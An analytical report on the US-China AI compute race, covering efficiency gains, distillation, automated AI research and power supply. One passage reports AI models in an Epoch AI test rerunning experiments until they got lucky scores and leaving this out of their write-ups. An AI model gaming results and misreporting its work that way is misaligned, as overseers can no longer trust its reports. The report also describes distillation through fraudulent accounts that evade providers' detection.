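| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Months to match the leader's current model |
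|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Pretraining of small models | 1.57 | 52 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 2.8 | 22 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Training | 3.5 | 19 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 10 |
| MIRI, median | Matching an existing model | 16 | 8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Matching an existing model | 60 | 6 |

Chinese developers do get new chips. If their compute also triples every year, the lag would be 11 months with a threefold yearly efficiency gain and seven months with a tenfold gain. The measured lag of four to eight months fits the faster rates better. MIRI's measure is the closest to what a follower experiences, because it includes whatever followers learn from leaders through published research or distillation. It probably also includes some training aimed at doing well on benchmarks, which would make followers seem to catch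 up faster than they do.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling training costs help both followers and leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. Through the access effect, a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, a given amount of spending buys better performance over time. This also benefits the developer with the most compute, which therefore tends to reach each new capability first.

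Suppose an American developer has 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run, a Chinese developer has 10²⁶, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient. The table shows their effective compute if both get the method at once, and if the Chinese developer gets it six months later. The last column uses the scaling law from the previous section, in which ten times as much compute cuts the error by 11%.

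| Situation | American effective compute | Chinese effective compute | Ratio | How much higher the Chinese model's error is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 10 | 12% |
| Both have the method | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10 | 12% |
| Only the American developer has it | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 100 | 26% |
| Six months later, both have it | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10 | 12% |

If both developers get the method at once, the Chinese developer can immediately train a model as good as the best American model from before the discovery, which is the access effect. But the American developer can also train a better model, and the ratio between them is still ten. If the Chinese developer gets the method six months later, the ratio rises to 100 for those six months and then returns to ten, provided the American developer has found nothing else in the meantime.

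Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so a constant delay in getting them leaves a lasting gap. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and Chinese developers get every method six months late, they are always behind by half a year of progress, a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A sevenfold gap in chips then becomes a 22-fold gap in effective compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the gap in effective compute is 12-fold.

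Delays in the spread of new methods probably hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed reports on their methods, so American companies can adopt them at once. American developers reveal much less. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Unpublished methods still spread when employees change jobs or other researchers find them independently.

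Secrecy may not protect a lead forever. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with small budgets still catch up eventually if some progress is shared across the field. The scaling law partly supports this, because each tenfold gain removes a smaller absolute amount of error. In the example, the Chinese model's error is 12% higher both before and after the discovery, but the absolute gap is smaller afterward because both models make fewer errors. Whether users notice the gap depends on the task.

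### Do most gains appear only at large scale?

The worked example assumes that a method helps large and small training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports tests showing that this assumption fails for the most important methods. The researchers first removed recent improvements from a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the improvements had each given less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the individual gains would predict 21.7-fold.

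Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the size of a notable training run in 2023, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

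The efficiency gain rises from 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, multiplying by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore have got less than half of the leader's efficiency gain. If future methods behave the same way, the performance effect will be stronger than the access effect, and having more chips will be a greater advantage.

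This evidence counts for less against Chinese developers than it first appears, because they already train at scales where the known large-scale methods work well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training phase was about 750 times larger than the 2023 run in the extrapolation. Developers in both countries also already use transformers, so the 2.3-fold difference does not apply between their current models. Such a difference would matter again if someone found a design that beat the transformer only in training runs too large for Chinese developers to carry out.

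Finding such a design also takes compute. A method that works very well at 10²⁷ FLOP may look useless in a small test, so a developer with only enough compute for small tests might discard it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that larger experiments make better methods easier to recognise, even for researchers with worse judgement. Chinese developers can copy methods that American developers discover, but only after learning what those methods are.

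The extrapolation is shaky. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate extrapolates to more than ten thousand times the compute used to train them. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data, which was the larger source of gains in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, or the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. They also assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that found much larger gains, sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute, which would strengthen the case that scale matters.

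*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. Researchers with few chips would look for methods that suit few chips, and DeepSeek's work on attention and memory is roughly what such a search would produce. But these methods save memory on American chips too.

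### How distillation saves compute

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Outsiders using a commercial model usually see only its answers, so they train the student on those or use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts.

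Training on a strong model's answers saves the most compute on difficult problems. In reinforcement learning, a student model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has to generate about 100 solutions to get a correct one to learn from, while a teacher model that succeeds half the time needs about two. The developer also avoids repeating the failed experiments that went into building the teacher.

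DistilBERT, an early distilled model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. DistilBERT was small and its teacher's parameters were public, so the compute saving could be very different for a leading model trained only on a teacher's answers.

Companies also routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trains DeepSeek-V4 to reproduce their abilities. Moonshot does much the same for Kimi K3. Neither process requires an American model, so a mention of distillation in a technical report is not evidence that a company copied a rival.

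### Did Chinese developers use American models' outputs?

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and it repeated the accusation in a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based the attribution on internet addresses, account data and information from other companies, but has not released enough evidence for outsiders to check it.

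DeepSeek had responded to the earlier accusation when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025. It told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3, the model underlying R1, included answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. This reply concerns only R1 and OpenAI, and it came before Anthropic's allegations.

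The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of how much distillation could have helped. If exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 80 billion tokens, or about 0.25% of the 33 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is too little to replace pretraining but a large amount for the later stages, in which developers use carefully chosen examples to teach a model to reason and use tools. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total less than a billion tokens and are unlikely to explain much of its progress by themselves. In some of them, however, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a reliable grader can improve a student model with fairly few tokens.

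scaling01 concludes that distillation explains some of the progress of Chinese models but that nobody outside the companies knows how much. Scores for the fastest-improving Chinese developers have risen faster than American scores since about August to October 2025 on the Intelligence Index, which would fit large-scale distillation. It would also fit simpler explanations, such as training on the kinds of task in the index or following a route that American developers had already shown to work.

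Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in American AI companies, argues that distillation matters most for the expensive last step from a strong model to a nearly leading one. In its view, Chinese developers also have talented researchers, strong models of their own and substantial compute, so distillation accounts for only part of their success. This seems right, because a developer needs a strong base model before it can make use of a strong teacher model's answers, and Kimi K3's design and size did not come from Claude.

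### The 2026 crackdown

American companies have responded by making their models harder to copy. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had built systems to detect distillation in its customers' traffic, tightened checks on the types of account that distillers used most, and begun sharing technical evidence with other AI developers and cloud companies. It was also working on ways to make its models' answers less useful as training data. Several American developers already hid their models' full reasoning, the most valuable material for distillation, and showed customers only a summary.

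An anonymous source partly blamed these safeguards for the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which suggests that the safeguards were having some effect by November. But companies often release models late for other reasons.

Distillation will be hard to stop completely. A developer can buy access through resellers or spread its requests over thousands of accounts, and each request may look like an ordinary customer's. Sequoia expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but not to end state-supported distillation. If one Chinese developer succeeds and publishes its model's parameters, others can distill that model without contacting an American company.

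American developers could also keep their best models to themselves for longer. Nobody can distil a model they cannot use. Anthropic, for example, initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. But a company that holds back its best model gives up revenue it needs to buy chips. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which the gap between open and closed models widens when a leading developer makes an advance, then closes as others work out what it did. Tighter safeguards would lengthen each cycle, probably by months rather than years, since published research and independent discovery would continue.

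### Matching a model and running it

Efficiency gains reduce a lead most when performance on a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers could do with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. Once a leader reaches such a ceiling, more compute barely improves its results, and followers catch up as costs fall. A Chinese model that summarises documents or answers customers' questions well enough can therefore compete on price with a more capable American one. But even a small lead can stay valuable in hacking, trading and other contests where the better system wins.

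A developer also needs chips to run its model after training it. If a new method halves the compute needed for each answer, a company with seven times as many chips as a rival using the same method can still produce seven times as many answers. The same holds for research experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distilling Claude could bring those two companies' models closer to it in ability, but it would not give them the chips to serve as many customers as Anthropic.

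## Does a compute lead reinforce itself?

A compute lead does reinforce itself, but there is no clear sign yet that this is making the American lead in capability grow. More chips let a developer run more experiments, earn more revenue and run more AI systems that do research, all of which can produce better models or pay for more chips. Whether the advantage keeps growing depends on how much further advantage each gain produces. If a 1% advantage produces a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, the total levels off at 2%. The advantage keeps growing only if each 1% produces at least another 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies essentially this test to AI progress.

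### More experiments, better methods

The first loop starts with research effort, which means researchers and the compute for their experiments. It produces better methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency. A standard economic model of research describes the process as:

growth rate of efficiency = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort, A is the efficiency already reached, and c is a constant. λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β is positive if good ideas get harder to find. For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so in the long run A is proportional to R^(λ/β).

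*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that λ/β, which measures how strongly efficiency responds to research effort, is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, a developer with seven times a rival's research effort would end up with methods about seven times as efficient. If it also had seven times the physical compute, it would have 49 times the effective compute. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, the rival would be about 19 months behind, compared with nine months from the gap in physical compute alone. The ratio would stay at 49, so this loop would enlarge the lead but not make it grow indefinitely.

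The measured lag of four to eight months is far shorter than the calculated 19 months. Methods spread between developers through publication, job changes and distillation, but the calculation assumes that each developer keeps its discoveries to itself. American developers also keep secrets from one another, so they repeat many of the same experiments, which reduces what the country gets from its total research compute.

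### Revenue that buys chips

In the second loop, a better model earns more revenue, which buys chips to train a still better one. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The leading models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so revenue has grown by about 8% per point. By the paper's estimate, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. That would raise revenue by roughly 42%, too little to pay for another doubling. In the terms used above, a 1% increase in compute leads to a further increase of about 0.5%. That figure is probably too high, because some of the revenue growth comes from customers finding more uses for existing models.

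Developers' budgets come mostly from outside investors rather than customers, so whether a compute lead reinforces itself depends heavily on what investors expect future models to earn. Investors can provide money much faster than customers do, but they can also stop suddenly. Spending that triples every year would eventually outgrow the economy. Local opposition is another limit, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

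The loop also breaks if developers cannot buy more chips. Memory makers have sold much of their output years ahead, so some of the extra spending raises prices instead of production. Export controls make the loop much stronger in the United States than in China. American developers can still compete for Nvidia's best chips, but Chinese developers cannot legally buy them, and Huawei already sells everything it can make. A successful Chinese model therefore brings its developer few extra chips at present, though its revenue helps pay for the expansion of Huawei and its suppliers.

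### AI systems that do AI research

In the third loop, developers use AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens once these systems match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's. One leading developer's chips could then do the work of at least a million top researchers, and probably several million. Such companies now employ thousands. A rival with a seventh of the chips could run a seventh as many AI researchers of the same quality.

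Part of this loop is already running. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI can also complete longer tasks. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

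Research also requires choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training text and adapting existing models. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, did the programming. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt on each problem was the baseline.

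The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the number of hours an expert needs to reach a score divided by the number a model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

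Progress looks less dramatic in the models' final scores, which doubled relative to the experts' every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. This measure ignores how much compute the models used. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a newly invented component. The human submissions had none either, so this may reflect the problems and the 40-hour limit more than a weakness of AI. A better reason for caution is that every problem came with a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant.

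If the three-month doubling carried over to real AI research, even a short lag would be a serious disadvantage, as it is with new training methods. If Chinese models were always five months behind, the American multiplier would be about 3.2 times as high (2^(5/3)), and a sevenfold gap in experimental compute would act like a 22-fold gap. With the older doubling time of 14 months, it would act like a ninefold gap. These figures are rough, because the multiplier measures time saved on one chip, and a larger cluster doesn't save time in the same proportion. Jaffe and Sherburn tested three Chinese models, but fitted the trend only to models that led the field when they were released.

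Epoch AI tested invention more directly by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a new technique for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this technique. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

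Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training but did not match its result.

Epoch AI chose a single technique, knowing that it had worked. Many human teams might also fail to match it in 3,000 hours. However the AI compares with human teams, its misleading write-ups are a problem because people have to check all of its work, which slows the loop. Together, the two studies suggest that AI is improving quickly at refining known methods but is still poor at finding new ones.

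Choosing what to work on is another skill. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work, but matched its concrete approaches much less closely. The test is biased because it counts good ideas that nobody pursued as misses.

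*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the third loop would sustain itself only if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from AI, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of roughly 0.6%.

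The loops also reinforce one another, and the paper's full condition adds their strengths. This loop's 0.6 and the revenue loop's 0.5 come to 1.1, just above the threshold. Both figures are probably too high, because the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper, and extra money cannot buy chips before they are made. Still, the loops together seem much closer to sustaining themselves than any one of them is alone.

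### Can research labour replace experimental compute?

AI systems that do research need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. If more thought can replace experiments, for example by making them better designed or smaller, the third loop can speed up on the chips a developer already has. Otherwise, millions of these AI researchers would have to wait to run their experiments on the same cluster.

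The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far buyers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, labour and compute can largely replace each other in research. If it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research, and if it is 0, researchers need the two in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, meaning the two are good substitutes. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment at their scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value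 is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

To see what the two results imply for a national lead, suppose that labour and compute have equal weight in research, and that an American developer has seven units of compute and a Chinese developer has one. The table gives the ratio of American to Chinese research effort.

| Who does the research | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0 |
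|---|---|---|
| People, seven units of labour on each side | 2 | 7 |
| AI, seven units of labour on the American side and one on the Chinese | 7 | 7 |

Good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is high. Once AI does the research, the labour also runs on chips, so the American developer regains its full sevenfold advantage whatever σ is.

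σ then determines whether progress can take off. Above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible, meaning that AI research speeds up so much that years of progress take months or less. Below 1, experimental compute limits everyone. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion would then require discoveries to get easier so quickly that human researchers could have set one off by themselves, which they consider fairly implausible. The American advantage in research effort would stay close to its advantage in chips.

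Neither estimate is reliable. Both are based on only 27 observations, one per company per year. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. A later Epoch AI estimate suggests the opposite for OpenAI, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of R&D compute in 2024.

Newer work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the 2025 findings inconclusive and proposes that developers run experiments that randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams receive. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about very large models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour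 but leaves limits on experimental compute to later research.

### Diminishing returns and leaks

If AI did all the research and compute were no obstacle, whether progress sped up would depend on λ/β, the return to research effort from the first loop. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months. At the rougher estimate of 1 used earlier, progress would continue at a constant rate. The data are too uncertain to rule out either outcome.

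If progress accelerated, a six-month lag would mean a far larger gap in capability than it does now. On the curve that this kind of model produces, the leader would make as much progress in the last six of those 18 months as it would in about 2.3 years at today's pace. A developer following the same path six months later would end the period behind by that amount.

Some forms of diminishing returns may not show up in historical averages. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One deep improvement, a training method called Muon, came from original human research and cut training time by 21%. If AI mostly finds shallow improvements, its contribution could be large at first and then fade. Time is also a limit. Chan and colleagues note that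 a training run can last three months or more, and adding AI researchers can't eliminate that wait.

Leaks could erase a lead much faster. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that American developers should pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models' parameters and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the most advanced system during an intelligence explosion. A stolen model would include everything the leader had gained from all three loops, but the thief would still have to run it on its own chips. With a seventh as many chips, it could run a seventh as many AI researchers, so the original developer could pull ahead again if it prevented further theft.

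### How soon do forecasters expect an explosion?

Forecasters disagree mainly about timing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, says he expects superintelligence by 2030. But he thinks it is naive to expect today's models to automate all office work, because they lack basic learning abilities.

Patel (2026) hosted a debate between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He reports that Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

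TasteVal has a large effect on some of these forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into a forecasting model with Kokotajlo's assumptions. The probability that choosing better experiments alone would set off an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that it applies to research at a much larger scale, and that AI improves just as fast at choosing which problems to work on.

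Other groups have been more cautious. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in August 2025, before the recent acceleration, a panel of experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave an 8% chance. Many people inside the industry think automated AI research is near. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*).

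For the compute race, these dates matter more than the exact probabilities. If Kokotajlo is right, the chips each country has in the next two or three years could decide the outcome, and China's progress in chipmaking in the 2030s would come too late to change much. The American lead in production is very large now. If full automation arrives around 2040, China has more than a decade to expand its supply, and the slower loops of experiments and revenue will matter more.

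### What would a compounding lead look like?

If a compute lead compounds, the difference in capability could keep growing while Chinese models stay five months behind, because both countries could be accelerating along the same path. A widening gap in ECI points between the best American and Chinese models on the same day would therefore be a better sign of compounding than a longer lag. That gap was about three points when DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024 and about five when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, even though the lag had fallen from more than a year to about five months. The wider gap fits a general speed-up since the first reasoning models in 2024, which could have happened without a compounding compute lead. Two release dates are also too few to establish a trend.

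Another sign would be faster gains in American efficiency without a matching rise in research spending. TasteVal's compute multiplier has accelerated in this way since December 2025, but its final scores have not. The American share of newly acquired compute has also risen, as we would expect from the revenue loop, but export controls and investors' money could be enough to explain that.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in a November update for METR that measurement is becoming more difficult as models improve. The most useful figures are also inside the companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast efficiency is improving, and how developers divide their R&D budgets between people, experiments and AI researchers. Some leading companies voluntarily publish parts of this, but coverage is uneven. Without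 similar figures from Chinese developers, outsiders could see American research speeding up and still not know whether China's was keeping pace.

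## What besides chips decides which country leads in AI?

Electricity, money, talent and the speed of adoption affect which country leads in AI. How much each one matters depends on whether leading means having the most capable model, doing the most work with AI, or getting the most economic or military benefit from it. The United States has the most capable models and almost certainly does the most work with AI. Benefit is much harder to measure and depends less on compute.

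The roughly sevenfold American advantage in chips gives the United States a lead of only months in AI capability, but it lets the country run about seven times as much AI work. The economic benefit also depends on whether companies change how they work, and some valuable military uses need very few chips.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the two governments as pursuing different kinds of leadership. The United States concentrates on the most advanced chips and models. China puts more emphasis on rapid adoption, using cheap models that are good enough for most jobs, though wide adoption also takes chips.

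### How much AI work can a country do?

Inference capacity limits how many users and agents a country can serve. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the number of agents that can run at once is roughly:

agents ≈ (chips × operations per second per chip) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per agent)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If it averages a tenth of that while running a model with 50 billion active parameters, it processes 2,000 tokens a second, enough for ten agents that each read and write 200 tokens a second. A million H100s could then run ten million agents, and seven million could run 70 million. These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but a country with seven times as many H100s would still run seven times as many agents if both countries used the same model.

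Revenue is a rough measure of how much paid work each country's companies do. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies generally charge less, so their share of the work is probably larger than their share of the revenue.

### Signs of a shortage in China

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after releasing Kimi K3. It said demand had nearly reached its capacity within 48 hours and that it would reopen subscriptions in batches. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, adds that many users found the model noticeably slower than the leading American ones.

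DeepSeek tightened the limits on its free service in November. Some users reached a daily limit after less than two hours, and the longest text they could enter fell to about 40,000 characters, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. An industry source told Yicai that DeepSeek may have to choose between training models, serving paying developers and serving free users. DeepSeek had already been answering users in very large batches, which made replies slow but left more chips for research, SemiAnalysis found.

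Price rises are weaker evidence of a shortage. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, reports that leading Chinese developers are charging more and introducing commercial licences, but attributes this to their need for better returns. SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs models for other businesses, lost 1.19 yuan on every yuan of revenue from its public cloud, according to the newsletter China AI Dispatch. Such a company would have to raise its prices even if chips were plentiful. The reason for DeepSeek's limits may also be commercial, since users suspect it is preparing a paid plan.

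Many of China's older and weaker chips sit idle while companies compete for the best ones. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames incompatible software and poor scheduling, among other things. At a conference in November, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, described other mismatches. Training needs large clusters, while many inference customers want only a few chips, and capacity that is fully used at peak hours sits idle at night. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports that a Tencent cloud executive told the same conference that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Tencent sells computing power, so it benefits when customers expect a shortage.

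American companies are short of compute too. Tesla has capped its employees' AI spending at $200 a week, much as Tencent gives its staff token budgets. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by a competitor, SpaceX. But Anthropic was able to rent 276,000 H100-equivalents there, more than three times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a US licence to provide Chinese developers with anything close to that much compute.

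Money also limits how much capacity Chinese companies can add. Rhodium Group calculates in *Examining China's AI Financing* that the combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. The free cash flow of the five largest American cloud companies also fell, from $191 billion to $14 billion, but they raised $163 billion of debt in those six months. Chinese AI companies rely on bank loans and share sales and have not yet turned to the bond market, so a fall in share prices could slow their expansion.

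### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is in electricity. It added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to official figures (The Star, *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows*, 2026). That is ten times the 53 gigawatts the United States added. American developers plan to add a record 86 gigawatts in 2026, but 28% is batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*, 2026).

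These totals overstate how many data centres either country could add, because solar and wind farms don't produce power all the time. In the SemiAnalysis report *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) count only the steady demand that new plants allow the grid to serve reliably. By that measure, the United States adds barely 15 gigawatts a year. A crude equivalent for China, excluding 315 gigawatts of solar and 119 of wind, is 109 gigawatts from coal, gas and other sources. This is about seven times the American figure, although it doesn't account for breakdowns or for old plants that closed. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, around three times the projected demand from all the world's data centres, according to Fortune (2026).

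American data centres can wait years for a grid connection. The wait is up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise power for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because they can't get transformers or high-voltage switches. Delivery times for gas turbines and large transformers have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. In China, the problem is more often that the regions with cheap power have few customers nearby.

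Many American companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually from gas. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that suppliers have firm orders for 75 gigawatts of this equipment. All the world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. On-site power can cost more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, and a year's delay costs far more than the extra spent on power.

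American data centers can be built quickly. SpaceX began clearing land for Colossus 2, the largest American site, in February 2025 and had 946 megawatts of computing equipment running by June 2026, partly on power from gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi (Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026)). Huawei began work at Horinger in October 2023 and had only 170 megawatts by August 2026 (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026)). About a quarter of the server racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly empty. Two sites can't represent two countries, but in this comparison China's abundant electricity did not make construction faster.

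### How much extra power do Chinese chips need?

Dividing each site's power by its computing capacity gives the power needed for one H100-equivalent. The table leaves out cooling, and the figures for Colossus 1 are from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 0.85 |
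| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 276,000 | 340 | 1.2 |
| Horinger, August 2026 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 | 2.1 |
| Horinger, building planned for 2028 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | 37,000 | 135 | 3.6 |

Horinger therefore needs about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same peak arithmetic speed. The gap is similar between single systems. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts, against 145 for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, and needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same speed.

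The planned building would need more than four times as much power as Colossus 2 by this measure, because the 950DT has slower 8-bit arithmetic than the 910C. But the 950DT's memory is faster, so the building would need only about 1.8 times as much power for the same memory bandwidth.

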